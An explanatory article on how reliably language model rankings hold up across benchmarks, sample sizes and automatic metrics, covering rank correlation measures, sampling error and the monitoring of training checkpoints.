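# The reliability of language model rankings across tasks and metrics, and their use in monitoring training

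## Rankings of language models and how their agreement is measured

A language model is a program that learns from a large body of text to predict how a text continues. A ranking of language models orders them from best to worst by their scores on a test. Developers use rankings to choose between finished models and to make decisions during training, such as which data to continue with, which experiment to stop, and which saved copy to keep. For decisions during training, a ranking must stay much the same under another reasonable test, another scoring method, or a slightly later copy of the model, but often it does not. Researchers use a small family of coefficients to measure how closely two rankings agree, and these are easy to misread.

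### Terms

Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training, in which the model learns to predict text. A model that has only been through pretraining is called a base model. Post-training turns a base model into an assistant or an agent. It includes fine-tuning, where the model learns from examples of the desired output, and reinforcement learning, where better answers earn a reward. Throughout a training run, the developer periodically saves copies of the model, called checkpoints. Each checkpoint is a working model that the developer can load and test before the run ends.

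A task is a kind of problem, such as summarising a news article in one sentence, with a set of test examples. A benchmark is a published task or collection of tasks. Base models do not reliably follow instructions, so testers often use few-shot prompting, in which they put a few solved examples in the prompt before the problem. The model then continues the pattern without further training. One-shot prompting uses a single solved example.

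An automatic metric is a rule or program that scores a model's output without a human judge. For multiple-choice questions, it can be the share of correct answers. For free text, it is often a measure of overlap, such as ROUGE, which compares the words of the output with those of a reference text. The evaluation set-up is all the choices that turn a task into a score, including the wording of the prompt, the number of examples shown, the answer format and the metric. If two laboratories use different set-ups, their scores on the same benchmark may not measure the same thing.

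In the theory of testing, a measurement is reliable if repeating it gives the same result, and valid if it measures what it is meant to measure. A metric that favours long summaries could put ten models in the same wrong order every time. Agreement between rankings is mainly evidence of reliability. *Gold vs. Translation* (2026) points out that agreement alone cannot establish validity, because strong models tend to do well on many benchmarks at once.

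### Why developers compare ranks

Scores on different tasks are not on a common scale. Maynez, Agrawal and Gehrmann (2023), in *Benchmarking Large Language Model Capabilities for Conditional Generation*, report that the larger version of Google's PaLM scored 50.7 on describing table cells and 28.6 on writing the first sentence of a news article, both by the same variant of ROUGE. This doesn't show that PaLM is better with tables than with news. There are presumably more acceptable ways to open a news story than to describe a few cells, so any model's overlap with a single reference text will tend to be lower for news. The order of the models is easier to compare across tasks. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 scored 51.9 and 34.0, ahead of PaLM on both tasks.

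Human judges could compare outputs directly, but training produces too many checkpoints for them to judge each one. Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, evaluated about 3,200 intermediate checkpoints from only twenty small training runs. Maynez and colleagues conclude that human evaluation is infeasible for monitoring a model in training, or for repeating every time a new model comes out. Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression*, note that even automatic testing of every checkpoint on dozens of benchmarks takes computing power that could go into training, and delays any correction the results might suggest. Developers therefore rely on imperfect scores that are easier to compute.

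An imperfect metric may still be good enough, because developers usually use scores to choose between options. If a metric gets the absolute scores of two candidate datasets wrong but ranks the better one higher, the developer will still make the right choice. Another reason to use automatic metrics only for comparison comes from earlier work cited by Maynez and colleagues, in which such metrics agreed closely with human judges about whole systems but were close to meaningless for single pieces of text. On that evidence, an automatic metric can support a claim that one model generates better text than another, but it is very little help in judging whether a given output is useful.

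Ranks also discard the size of the gap between models. A model ranks one place above the next whether it leads by a tenth of a point or by twenty points. Much of the instability in rankings comes from swaps between models that perform about equally well.

### Three different comparisons

Three comparisons go under the name of ranking, and evidence about one does not automatically transfer to the others.

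Checkpoints from the same training run share the same data, architecture and evaluation set-up, and differ only in the amount of training. Developers strongly expect later checkpoints to be better. If a score drops, either something has gone wrong or the score is noisy, and noise is a plausible explanation because neighbouring checkpoints are nearly the same model.

Two competing training runs have no expected order. A developer trains two models that differ in one respect, say the pretraining data, and wants to know which will end up better. Training both to the end at full size would settle the question, but few developers can afford to do that more than once. In practice, they decide from partly trained checkpoints or from small models that stand in for large ones, so it matters whether the early or small-model ranking matches the final one.

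Finished models can differ in size, architecture, data and post-training. The gaps in performance between them are often wide, which makes them easier to rank. But a prompt or answer format that suits one model may not suit another, a problem that rarely arises between two checkpoints of the same run.

Maynez and colleagues looked for the tasks, methods and metrics best suited to monitoring improvements in language generation, meaning a selection that robustly produces reliable model rankings. They ran eight models of the time, from the 3-billion-parameter LongT5 to the 540-billion-parameter PaLM, on 27 generation tasks in 14 languages. Each task involved either summarising text or putting structured data into words. Some models were given one-shot prompts, some were fine-tuned on the task, and the two PaLM models were tested both ways, which gave ten model settings and 45 pairs to compare.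 The prompts were deliberately plain ("Summarize the following article:"), because a prompt refined on one model gives that model an unfair advantage. The team then measured how often random subsets of the test examples could separate each pair, and checked whether different metrics agreed on the order. For most datasets, 500 examples were enough for a stable ranking.

The study's design only partly addresses its question, because all eight models had finished pretraining and it ranked no series of checkpoints or competing training runs. The results are direct evidence about comparing finished models. They apply to monitoring training only if the differences that separate PaLM from T5 also separate successive checkpoints.

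### Counting pairs

Take two rankings of the same *n* models. The models form *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs: 10 pairs for five models, 45 for ten, 120 for sixteen. A pair is concordant if both rankings put the same model ahead and discordant if they do not. Write C for the number of concordant pairs and D for the number of discordant ones. If there are no ties, Kendall's tau is

tau = (C − D) / (C + D).

A rank correlation coefficient equals 1 when two rankings are identical and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. Its average value is 0 for unrelated rankings.

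The same counts yield two more measures. The reversal rate is the share of pairs whose order flips, D / (C + D). Decision accuracy is the share that keeps its order, C / (C + D), and the term applies where one comparison is cheap and the other is the costly target. Heineman and colleagues define it for the choice between pretraining datasets. For each pair of datasets *a* and *b*, they train small models s_a and s_b and large models m_a and m_b, and score all four on a benchmark B. The pair counts as correct if

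sign(B(s_a) − B(s_b)) = sign(B(m_a) − B(m_b)),

that is, if the small models point to the dataset that also wins at large scale. Decision accuracy is the average over all pairs. With the 25 datasets in their experiments there are 300.

Tau and decision accuracy carry the same information. Without ties every pair is either concordant or discordant, so D is the total minus C, and tau equals twice the concordant share minus one. Turned round:

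share of pairs that agree = (tau + 1) / 2.

A tau of 0.52 means that 76% of pairs agree, and a tau of 0.76 means that 88% do. The reversal rate is (1 − tau) / 2, or 24% and 12% in these cases. This conversion is worth doing routinely, because the same result looks mediocre as a tau of 0.52 and respectable as a decision accuracy of 76%. Guessing gives a tau of about 0 but a decision accuracy of about 50%.

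Spearman's rho works from each model's change of position. If *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks, then without ties

rho = 1 − 6 Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1)).

Since the formula squares *d*, one model that moves far lowers rho more than several models that each move one place.

Suppose five models rank A, B, C, D, E on one task and B, A, C, E, D on another. Two of the ten pairs flip, A with B and D with E, and the other eight agree, so tau is (8 − 2)/10 = 0.6. Four models move by one place each, so the squared differences in rank sum to 4 and rho is 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. If the second task instead gives A, C, B, E, D, two pairs again flip, B with C and D with E, and tau and rho are unchanged. But A is now first on both tasks, so a developer who keeps only the best model would choose the same one from either ranking. Neither coefficient distinguishes this from the first case, where the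 developer's choice would depend on the task.

The order B, C, A, D, E does show how tau and rho differ. It also has two flipped pairs, so tau stays at 0.6, but rho falls to 0.7 because both flips come from A dropping two places.

Tau gives every pair of models equal weight, regardless of rank, so some researchers also measure agreement among the top models. *Gold vs. Translation* reports how many of the five best models two benchmarks share. For a Swedish school test and a translated benchmark, tau was 0.89 and the top five were the same models.

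Rho and pairwise agreement can also give different impressions of the same data. *RehearsalBench* (2026), a benchmark on forecasting what follows when a company changes something, compares its ranking of 12 models with their ranking on real changes. Rho was 0.92, and the benchmark picked the better forecaster in 89% of pairs. Ignoring ties, 89% corresponds to a tau of about 0.78, so a reader who compared this rho with another study's tau would overestimate the benchmark's agreement. Ranking the models by price picked the better forecaster in 67% of pairs, and LMArena, a leaderboard based on public votes, did so in 60%, not far above the 50% expected by chance. *RehearsalBench* also shows how rankings can exaggerate a disagreement because they omit the size of the gaps between scores. One model ranked second on the benchmark and fifth on the real changes, but the models in fourth to eighth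 place on the real changes scored within 0.2 of one another.

There is no general threshold for how many pairs of models can change order between two rankings before the disagreement matters. The most informative comparison may be with the reversals that occur when nothing important has changed. *RankShift* (2026) takes this approach for systems that convert documents into structured text. It ranks 16 models under different procedures for aligning their output with the correct version before scoring. Among procedures of the same kind, about 17% of the 120 model pairs changed order, which the study treats as ordinary ranking noise. Between procedures of two different kinds, six of nine comparisons had reversal rates of 25 to 36%, significantly above that baseline.

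Pearson's r, a third coefficient, correlates the scores themselves instead of the ranks, so it reflects the size of the gaps between systems but can be distorted by a single extreme value. *Tangled up in BLEU* (2020) demonstrates this with 22 English-to-German translation systems. When ten systems drawn at random included the most extreme outlier, every automatic metric correlated with human scores at above 0.97. In samples without the two outliers, the correlations differed between metrics, and some metrics usually did much better than the old standard, BLEU. *Estimating Machine Translation Difficulty* (2025) prefers tau for a related reason, because most of its scores lie between roughly 90 and 100, and this narrow range magnifies the effect of outliers on Pearson's r. *Do These LLM Benchmarks Agree?* (Perlitz, Gera and colleagues, 2024) found that Pearson's r ran about 0.2 above tau on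 the same pairs of benchmarks, so the two coefficients need different thresholds for "high agreement". A cutoff of 0.8 for both is stricter for tau.

### Ties

The conversion from tau to a share of pairs depends on there being no ties. Ties are common on small tests, where only a few distinct scores are possible, and on tasks where every model does nearly perfectly or hopelessly. The usual remedy is a variant, tau-b, which *Estimating Machine Translation Difficulty* writes out as

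tau-b = (C − D) / √((C + D + T₁)(C + D + T₂)).

T₁ is the number of pairs tied only in the first ranking, and T₂ is the number tied only in the second. Pairs tied in both are excluded from the calculation.

Suppose one task ranks five models A, B, C, D, E with no ties, and a second, coarser task ties A, B and C at the top and D and E at the bottom. The six pairs that cross between the two groups are all concordant, and the other four are tied in the second ranking only. Tau-b is then 6 / √(6 × 10), or 0.77. The conversion formula would turn this into 89% agreement, even though the second task orders only 60% of the pairs. Decision accuracy by the sign formula is 60%, because it counts a pair tied on only one task as a mismatch. Both treatments are valid, but tau-b penalizes such ties less, so when there are many ties a study should report which measure it used and how many ties there were.

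### Pools of very unequal models

The choice of models is a more damaging problem. Suppose two tasks both rank five strong models above five weak ones, but order the models within each group at random. The tasks will agree on all 25 pairs that contain a strong and a weak model and, on average, on five of the ten pairs within each group. That makes 35 of 45 pairs, or 78%, and a tau of 0.56, even though neither task is better than chance for choosing among the five strong models.

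Clarke and Dietz (2024), in *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment*, found that language model and human judgements of search results ranked search systems similarly overall but agreed much less about the best ones. Across 75 systems, the two rankings had a tau of 0.89, which an earlier paper took as grounds for replacing human judges with a language model. Tau fell to 0.84 when Clarke and Dietz removed the 15 weakest systems. Among the top 20 by human judgement it was 0.51, with 24% of pairs swapped. The system ranked first by the language model's judgements was fifth by human judgement. Clarke and Dietz acknowledge that some of this may be statistical noise, since people had judged only 27 queries. Still, the weak agreement at the top matters because a new search method has to be compared with the best existing systems.

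Perlitz and colleagues found the same effect across more than 40 benchmarks. For a given number of models, agreement was lower when the models were adjacent in the ranking than when they came from anywhere in it, and the difference was larger for smaller groups. They recommend reporting agreement at several levels of closeness. The rival runs and successive checkpoints compared when monitoring training are almost always close together, so a coefficient from a broad public leaderboard will tend to overstate the agreement for them.

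The choice of models can even reverse the sign of the correlation between two benchmarks. In *BenchScope*, Sha and Zhao (2026) compared two components of the Open LLM Leaderboard, one on mathematics and one on multi-step reasoning. The correlation between them was about +0.5 across all 4,576 models but −0.64 in a curated subset of 188. Sha and Zhao attribute the reversal to model size. Large models do better than small ones on both tests, and this shared advantage dominates the correlation when the pool includes models of every size. Within the narrower subset, models that did better on one test tended to do worse on the other.

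### Small pools

Two rankings of only a few models can easily agree closely by chance. Five models have 120 possible orders. One of these matches a given ranking in every pair, four differ from it in one pair, and nine differ in two. A tau of 0.6 allows two differing pairs, so 14 of the 120 orders reach 0.6 or more, and an unrelated test would do so 12% of the time. Getting below the customary 5% with five models requires a tau of at least 0.8, which allows only one differing pair. With ten models, a tau of 0.6 is far stronger evidence that two tests are related, because fewer than 1% of random orders reach it.

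Perlitz and colleagues measured this instability by recomputing tau for different sets of models. In their smallest sets, the standard deviation of tau approached 0.25. For one pair of chat assistant benchmarks, tau ranged from about 0.65 to 0.99 depending on the models. They advise using at least ten models, drawn at random from the full range. This stabilises tau, but drawing from the full range also tends to make the benchmarks appear to agree more, which is why they also give advice about the closeness of the models.

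Agreement beyond chance is a weak standard. The calculation above tests whether two rankings are unrelated, and few people believe that of two language benchmarks. A developer needs to know whether agreement is high enough to act on, and tau can be far beyond chance even when the two rankings order a quarter of the model pairs differently.

### Five models and four benchmarks

Hakimov, Osswald and colleagues (2026), in *Language Equality has a Price*, had nine models play 14 dialogue games in 30 languages, including all the official languages of the European Union. The score combines the share of games a model finishes with how well it plays them. To see how this score relates to established ones, they compared the English ranking of five models with four outside benchmarks: LMArena, GPQA Diamond (difficult science questions), Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions from many fields) and BrowseComp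 (finding obscure information on the web).

| Outside benchmark | Tau | Flipped pairs, of 10 | Random orders with this tau or higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena | 0.60 | 2 | 12% |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.40 | 3 | 24% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 0.20 | 4 | 41% |
| BrowseComp | 0.00 | 5 | 59% |

Hakimov and colleagues rightly call these values descriptive rather than significant. They still interpret the order of the values, noting that agreement declines as the benchmarks move away from interactive language use, as would be expected if the games capture something the other benchmarks miss. They may be right, but the evidence is weak. With ten pairs, tau can only change in steps of 0.2, so each step down in the table is one more flipped pair. One of those flips is on Humanity's Last Exam, where GLM-5.2 scores 40.5 and GPT-5.4 scores 39.8. The developers reported these scores themselves, under differing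 protocols.

They also trace much of the disagreement to one model, Nemotron-3-Ultra, which ranks third of the five in the games but 91st on LMArena. The published scores only partly support this. On GPQA Diamond, Nemotron accounts for two of the three flips, and removing it raises tau from 0.40 to 0.67. On BrowseComp, it accounts for two of the five flips, and tau stays at zero without it.

Nemotron's third place is itself uncertain. It scored 68.2 in the English games, against 65.6 for GLM-5.2 and 64.8 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Each model played only one run in each language, so there is no estimate of how much scores vary between runs. Had Nemotron scored just 3.5 points lower, it would have come last of the five, and the weak agreement between rankings would have become fairly strong, with a tau of 0.8 with GPQA Diamond, 0.6 with Humanity's Last Exam and 0.4 with BrowseComp.

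Three weaker models in the study also have published GPQA scores. Adding them brings the pool to eight models and 28 pairs. The two rankings disagree on the order of four pairs, and tau with GPQA Diamond rises from 0.40 to 0.71. Fewer than 1% of random orders would agree this closely, so the result now easily passes a significance test, but the order of the original five models is as uncertain as before.

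## How many test examples a ranking needs

In the dialogue-game comparison, a drop of 3.5 points would have moved one model from third place to last. Differences of that size arise easily when a test is short, because a benchmark's questions are a sample of those its makers could have asked, and another sample would have given each model a slightly different score. This sampling error shrinks as the test grows, so a ranking needs more examples to reliably separate models with closer scores.

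### Two models on 500 questions

Suppose that model A would answer 70% of all possible questions of some kind correctly and model B 72%, and that a developer tests them on 500 questions. The standard error of a score is its typical distance from the true value. For a share of correct answers *p* on *n* questions it is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), or about 2 points for each model here. If each model gets its own 500 questions, the two errors are independent and their squares add:

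standard error of the gap = √((0.70 × 0.30 + 0.72 × 0.28) / 500) = 2.9 points.

The true gap of 2 points is smaller than this. Under a normal distribution, B comes out ahead only about 76% of the time.

Developers usually give both models the same questions, which helps a great deal. A question that is hard for both models lowers both scores and leaves the gap alone. Only the questions that exactly one model gets right affect the gap. Suppose these make up 10% of the total, with B alone right on 6% and A alone right on 4%. Then

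standard error of the gap = √((0.10 − 0.02²) / 500) = 1.4 points,

and B comes out ahead about 92% of the time. With separate questions, the developer would need about 2,070 per model to do as well.

The assumption that two models differ on 10% of questions suits fairly similar models. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared more than 100,000 pairs of models on shared questions and found that, as a rule of thumb, the standard error of the gap between two models is about the same as that of one model's own score. For models that score near 70%, this implies that they differ on about 21% of questions, and B would come out ahead about 84% of the time. Two runs that differ in a single training choice should differ on fewer questions than two unrelated models, so pairing should reduce the standard error of their gap more.

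Getting the order right is easier than proving it. By the usual 5% standard of statistical significance, B has to lead by 1.96 standard errors, or 2.8 points with shared questions. It will do so only 29% of the time, although it leads 92% of the time. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for the number of questions needed to detect a true gap δ:

*n* = (*z*₁ + *z*₂)² *V* / δ².

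*V* is the variance of the difference between the two models' scores on a question. The *z* values depend on the permitted rates of false alarms and missed differences. For rates of 5% and 20%, the square of their sum is 7.85. In the example with shared questions, getting a significant result 80% of the time takes about 1,950 questions, while ranking the models correctly 95% of the time takes about 670. Halving the gap quadruples both numbers. A developer who must continue one of two equally expensive runs can reasonably pick the one more likely to be better, but a published claim that one model is better needs the stricter standard.

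In one example, Miller calculates that detecting a gap of 3 points takes 969 questions, and he advises that new tests contain at least 1,000. The calculation assumes a correlation of 0.5 between the models' scores but mistakenly uses a variance of 1/9, which corresponds to a correlation of one third. The correct variance is 1/12, which gives about 730 questions.

### Repeated answers, related questions and very small tests

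A model's score would change with a different set of questions, and also with a second attempt at the same questions, because language models usually generate text partly at random. Wang calls these two sources of error data noise and prediction noise, and finds that prediction noise is typically larger in paired comparisons. Averaging several answers per question reduces prediction noise. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, a model at 50% needs a lead of about 11 points for significance if the analysis ignores pairing, 8 points with pairing, and 2 to 4 points with pairing and averaging. Wang also compared two training runs on 500 software-repair tasks. The lead was 1.7 standard errors with pairing alone and 3.5 after averaging each task's result over five consecutive checkpoints, which also smooths the fluctuation between checkpoints.

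These formulas treat the questions as independent, but many benchmarks ask several questions about one passage or vary the numbers in one template. A model that misreads the passage may fail every question about it. Miller found that allowing for this raised the standard error on one reading test from 0.44 to 1.34 points. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, drew sets of 100 school mathematics problems and measured how much one model's score varied from set to set. The standard deviation was 2.7 points when the problems came from 100 templates and 9.2 when they came from ten templates with ten variants each. The effect depends on how similar the related items are. For sets of 40 software-repair tasks, the standard deviation rose only from 7.1 to 9.0 points when all the tasks came from two code repositories instead of being drawn at random.

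Qiu warns that a 10-point gap between candidates can be noise when a test draws on few sources. This applies most directly to candidates tested on different problems. If both are tested on the same ten templates, some of the variation cancels out, though Qiu did not measure how much. In either case, it is better to use as many sources as possible, which takes no extra effort when the sources already exist.

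Error bars can themselves be unreliable on very small tests. Miller's error bars rely on the central limit theorem, by which averages of many independent scores are roughly normally distributed. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, argue that this approach fails below a few hundred questions. If a model answers all of 20 questions correctly, the usual formula gives a standard error of zero, as if its true accuracy were certainly 100%. The two methods they recommend, the Wilson interval and a simple Bayesian one, both put the lower end of the interval at about 84%. In their simulations with 100 questions, the usual 95% intervals contained the true value 92.5% of the time, a modest shortfall that becomes much larger with ten or thirty questions. For comparing two models they favour the Bayesian method, which also gives the probability that one model is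 better than the other.

### The resampling experiment

Maynez and colleagues used the Wilcoxon rank-sum test to decide whether a random subset of examples could separate the two models in each of their 45 pairs of model settings. The test sorts the individual scores of both models together from lowest to highest and checks whether one model's scores rank higher than expected by chance. They counted a pair as distinguishable when the p-value was below 0.05. They drew many random subsets of each size.

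Their conclusion that 500 examples are enough for most datasets overstates their results. At 500 examples, the share of distinguishable pairs ranged from 30% to 93%, with a median of 84%. On a typical dataset, about seven of the 45 pairs still could not be distinguished.

Many of the resolved pairs were also easy to tell apart. Of the 45 pairs, 24 compared a one-shot model with a fine-tuned one. On ToTTo, the task of describing table cells, the worst fine-tuned model scored almost 14 points above the best one-shot model, while the six fine-tuned models were within 2 points of each other. On this task, the share of distinguishable pairs rose only from 57% with 50 examples to 59% with 500, and reached 83% only with 7,500. The score gaps between successive checkpoints are more like those among the six fine-tuned models than those across the whole pool.

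The rank-sum test, however, is unpaired. It treats the two models' scores as if they came from different examples, and so loses the advantage of testing both models on the same ones. A paired test, such as the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, would probably have separated many pairs of models with fewer examples.

The experiment counts a significant difference in either direction and does not check whether the subset puts the models in the same order as the full test set, so a "distinguishable" pair may be in the wrong order. An indistinguishable pair may still be in the right order most of the time, as A and B were. The rank-sum test and the average score can also rank the models differently. For example, a model that usually writes slightly better summaries but sometimes fails completely may rank higher on the test but have the lower average. The experiment gives a rough idea of when differences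 become detectable, but it does not give the probability that a ranking from 500 examples is right.

### Many small tests or one large one

From this experiment, Maynez and colleagues recommend testing on small subsets of more tasks. They support the advice with a thought experiment that has three premises:

- Each of two tasks orders a pair of models wrongly 10% of the time with 500 examples, and 5% of the time with 1,000.
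- The errors on the two tasks are independent.
- The developer can afford 1,000 examples in all.

A ranking from one task with 1,000 examples is wrong 5% of the time. If the examples are split between two tasks with 500 each, each task's ranking is wrong 10% of the time, but both are wrong only 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the time, so splitting the budget looks five times safer.

But the two tasks will also give different rankings 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 18% of the time, and the developer still has to choose a model. Maynez and colleagues give the 18% figure but no rule for this case. If the developer chooses at random, half of those choices will be wrong, and the total error will be 1% + 9% = 10%. This is the same as the error from one small test alone, and twice the error from the large one.

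A better rule is to combine the margins. When a task puts two models in the wrong order, the margin is usually small, so a clear lead on the other task will outweigh it. Wang suggests dividing each margin by its standard error to get a *z*-score, adding the *z*-scores and, with equal weights, dividing by the square root of the number of tasks. If the two tasks have the same true gap and the same noise, the combined result is wrong 3.5% of the time. A single test of 1,000 examples would have the same error rate, because normal sampling error would reduce it from 10% to 3.5%, not to the 5% in the thought experiment.

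Considering the size of each win can also change a ranking based on the number of wins. In a hypothetical example from Miller, one model leads on a mathematics test by 3.6 standard errors and trails on two other tests by about 1.5 and 1.6. The second model wins more tests, but Miller concludes that the evidence favours the first, whose lead is the only statistically significant one. Combining the *z*-scores with equal weights gives 0.3, which is close to a tie.

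Adding a third task and taking a majority vote lowers the error to 2.8%, but this takes 1,500 examples in total, and a single test of that size would be wrong about 1.3% of the time. Running the third task only when the first two disagree gives the same 2.8% error with 1,090 examples on average. A single test of 1,090 examples would be wrong 2.9% of the time.

If sampling error were the only problem, splitting the budget across tasks would gain almost nothing. The case for splitting it is strong when a whole dataset can favor the wrong model, for instance because its reference texts reward an odd style. More examples from that dataset will not correct the error. Suppose that model B's true lead over model A averages 2 points across tasks, with a standard deviation of 2 points between tasks, and that the models differ on 10% of questions. With 1,000 shared questions in total, the chance of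 ranking B first is 81% with one task, 88% with two and 95% with ten. Maynez and colleagues have this benefit in mind when they compare a set of tasks to an investment portfolio, although their arithmetic does not show it.

The argument still assumes that errors on the two tasks are independent. If their correlation were 0.5, both tasks would give the wrong result 5.5% of the time instead of 1%. A shared metric could easily cause such a correlation. In the same study, one-shot outputs were on average two to three times as long as the reference texts, and overlap metrics are sensitive to length. Adding more tasks scored in the same way would repeat the error.

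It also assumes that the tasks share one true order. *Submodular Benchmark Selection* (2026) offers some support, reporting that scores on different benchmarks are so strongly correlated that a few well-chosen ones should predict the rest. But part of that correlation comes from weak models that do badly everywhere, and this part doesn't show much about how similarly good models compare. If model A is better at mathematics and model B at summarising, their true order differs between the two tasks, and no voting rule will correct that.

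### Shrinking a benchmark while keeping its order

Developers who shrink an existing benchmark must also choose between cutting tasks and cutting examples. Perlitz, Bandel and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Benchmarking (of Language Models)*, studied HELM, a benchmark with 16 core tasks and about 65,000 examples that could cost over $10,000 to run on one model. Using a tenth of the examples left the ranking of 37 models nearly unchanged, and even after a 400-fold cut the models stayed in much the same small groups. Adjacent models often swapped places even when every example was used, but for models two places apart, a quarter of the computation was enough to keep the error rate below 5%. Removing whole tasks made the ranking far less reliable than removing examples did, which is better evidence for Maynez and colleagues' advice than their thought experiment.

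The team used these results to build a procedure called Flash-HELM. It first tests a new model on a very small sample, then moves to larger samples only if the model may belong near the top. On seven new models, it gave ranks close to the full benchmark's with up to 200 times less computation.

Other researchers have tried to choose the examples carefully. *tinyBenchmarks* (Polo, Weber and colleagues, 2024) found that 100 curated questions were enough to estimate a model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test with about 14,000 questions. *Random Is Almost Enough?* (Ling, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) compared several methods on 70 benchmarks and found that plain random sampling was highly competitive. The table gives the average error, in points, of the estimated scores on the 44 text benchmarks, by the share of examples kept.

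| Method | 2% kept | 10% kept | 50% kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 7.37 | 3.17 | 1.05 |
| Anchor Points | 7.68 | 6.78 | 4.72 |
| TinyBenchmarks | 7.45 | 3.26 | 1.45 |
| ZipBench | 6.48 | 3.03 | 1.10 |
| BestRand | 6.27 | 2.67 | 0.85 |

BestRand, Ling and colleagues' own method, draws many random subsets, runs a few models that take little compute on a larger pool of examples, and keeps the subset on which those models' average scores are closest to their averages on the pool. This is meant to avoid the occasional bad draw. Ling and colleagues attribute bad draws largely to subsets that happen to be easier or harder than the full set, which shifts all models' scores together.

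A shift that is the same for every model does not change their order, so these errors exaggerate the risk to a ranking as long as every model gets the same subset. If a developer draws a fresh subset for each checkpoint, the shift can differ between checkpoints and affect their order. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) reports results consistent with this. Its 40-task version of an agent benchmark needs 17% of the runs and mostly preserves the order of 24 entries, with a tau of 0.95, or about seven flipped pairs out of 276. Choosing the tasks carefully made the scores more accurate but improved the ranking little, and any balanced subset of that size kept most of the order.

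How far a benchmark can shrink depends on what the developer wants to rank and how finely. *CompanionBench* (2026), a test of emotional companionship, needs about 200 of its 496 English items for a stable overall ranking, with an average rho of 0.987 against the full set. It needs at least 300 items to rank models on one ability that appears in only about a fifth of the conversations. *Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026) cuts 350 coding tasks to 80, using a selection procedure designed to preserve the order only of pairs more than 5 points apart.

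All these figures measure agreement with the full benchmark, which is a sample with its own error. A subset of 200 of the 496 items also contributes 40% of the total it is compared with, so the two are bound to agree fairly well, and a rho of 0.987 overstates how well the subset would predict the ranking on new questions.

Random samples are also preferable for monitoring training because methods that select particular questions rely on the results of earlier models, and a developer hopes the next model will be better than those. In their 2026 study of efficient benchmarking, Bowyer and colleagues tested this by selecting questions using the results of the weaker half or the weaker 70% of a pool of models, then evaluating only the top 30%. A random sample did better than all but one of the selection methods, and was statistically hard to distinguish from that one. That method did poorly when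 the new models resembled the old ones.

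## Whether different metrics rank systems alike

A larger test reduces sampling error but cannot correct a metric that scores the wrong thing. Suppose the reference text for a news summary is "The mayor opened the new bridge on Monday." One model writes "The mayor closed the new bridge on Monday." Another writes "On Monday, the city's mayor inaugurated its new bridge." The second is better, but metrics that count shared words give the first a much higher score. Such mistakes matter for a ranking only if they favour some models over others, and much of the research on metrics is about when this happens.

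### How the metrics work

BLEU, originally a translation metric, measures what share of the output's one- to four-word sequences also occur in the reference. It penalizes outputs shorter than the reference. In the bridge example, the false sentence matches the reference on seven of its eight words and five of its seven two-word sequences. The accurate sentence matches on six of its nine words and two of its eight two-word sequences.

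ROUGE comes from work on summaries and gives more weight to recall, the share of the reference that the output covers. The ROUGE-L variant finds the longest series of words that occur in the same order in both texts, with gaps allowed. If this series has L words, the usual score is

F = 2L / (words in the output + words in the reference).

The false sentence scores 0.88 and the accurate one 0.47.

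chrF compares sequences of characters, so it gives partial credit for related forms of a word. The Finnish words "talossa" (in the house) and "talosta" (out of the house) share their first five letters, which earns credit under chrF and none under a metric that compares whole words. This makes chrF better suited to languages with many word endings.

Learned metrics use a language model to measure similarity of meaning. BERTScore matches words by their embeddings, which are numerical representations of each word in its context. BLEURT is a model fine-tuned on human ratings to predict how people would rate an output, given the reference. COMET does the same for translation but also takes the source text as input, and its variant CometKiwi works without a reference. Such metrics can learn that "inaugurated" is close in meaning to "opened" and that "closed" contradicts it, but they are not guaranteed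 to.

A general-purpose language model can act as the judge. The tester instructs it, for instance, to compare a summary with the article and score it from 1 to 6, or to pick the better of two summaries. A competent judge would detect that "closed" is false. The method works for almost any task, but the scores depend on the instructions and the choice of judge.

All these metrics need generated text. Developers can instead score multiple-choice tasks by accuracy or by the probability the model gives each answer, and compute bits per byte from the probability it gives an existing text.

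### Whole systems and single outputs

A metric can be poor at judging single outputs and still rank systems well. Suppose model B's outputs are always 3 points better than model A's, and the metric's score for each output has a random error with a standard deviation of 20 points. B will score higher than A on a single example only 54% of the time, but its average score over 500 examples will be higher 99% of the time.

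Averaging only removes errors that are unrelated to the system. If the metric also adds 4 points to everything written in A's style, A will get the higher average score, and more examples will only make the wrong result more certain.

The metric that is best at ranking whole systems may not be the best at scoring single segments of text. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) compared human ratings of translations with scores from 48 methods. Judges built on large language models were best at identifying the better system. On single segments, the three best were chrF and two metrics based on embeddings, BERTScore and YiSi-1. This surprised the organisers, who call for further analysis. For monitoring training, agreement about whole systems is more relevant.

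### Three metrics on six fine-tuned models

Maynez and colleagues calculated Spearman's rho between ROUGE-L, chrF and BLEURT on their fine-tuned models. The three metrics agreed closely on most datasets. They agreed less where the models' scores were close together, either because all the models did well, as on ToTTo, or because all did badly. For example, the six fine-tuned models scored between 7.3 and 7.9 on ROUGE-L when writing English section headings for Spanish instructions. With gaps this small, a slight difference in what two metrics measure can change the models' order.

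High agreement on the other datasets is weaker evidence than it looks. With six models, two unrelated rankings would reach a rho of 0.77 or more about 5% of the time. Some pools also mixed models of very different quality, which inflates agreement. On Japanese news, for example, three models trained almost entirely on English scored about 4.5, while the other three scored from 38.7 to 43.7.

The team used ROUGE to select systems as well as to rank them. For each dataset, they kept the checkpoint of each fine-tuned model with the best combined ROUGE score on a validation set. The effect was probably small, but this method favours outputs that score well on ROUGE over outputs that readers would prefer.

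### Outputs of the wrong length

The problem with one-shot models was the length of their outputs. A fine-tuned model learns from its training examples how long an answer should be, but a model with a single example in its prompt often keeps writing, and some outputs reached the maximum length allowed. Even after Maynez and colleagues cut off the longest outputs, one-shot outputs averaged two to three times the length of the references, while fine-tuned outputs averaged 80% of it.

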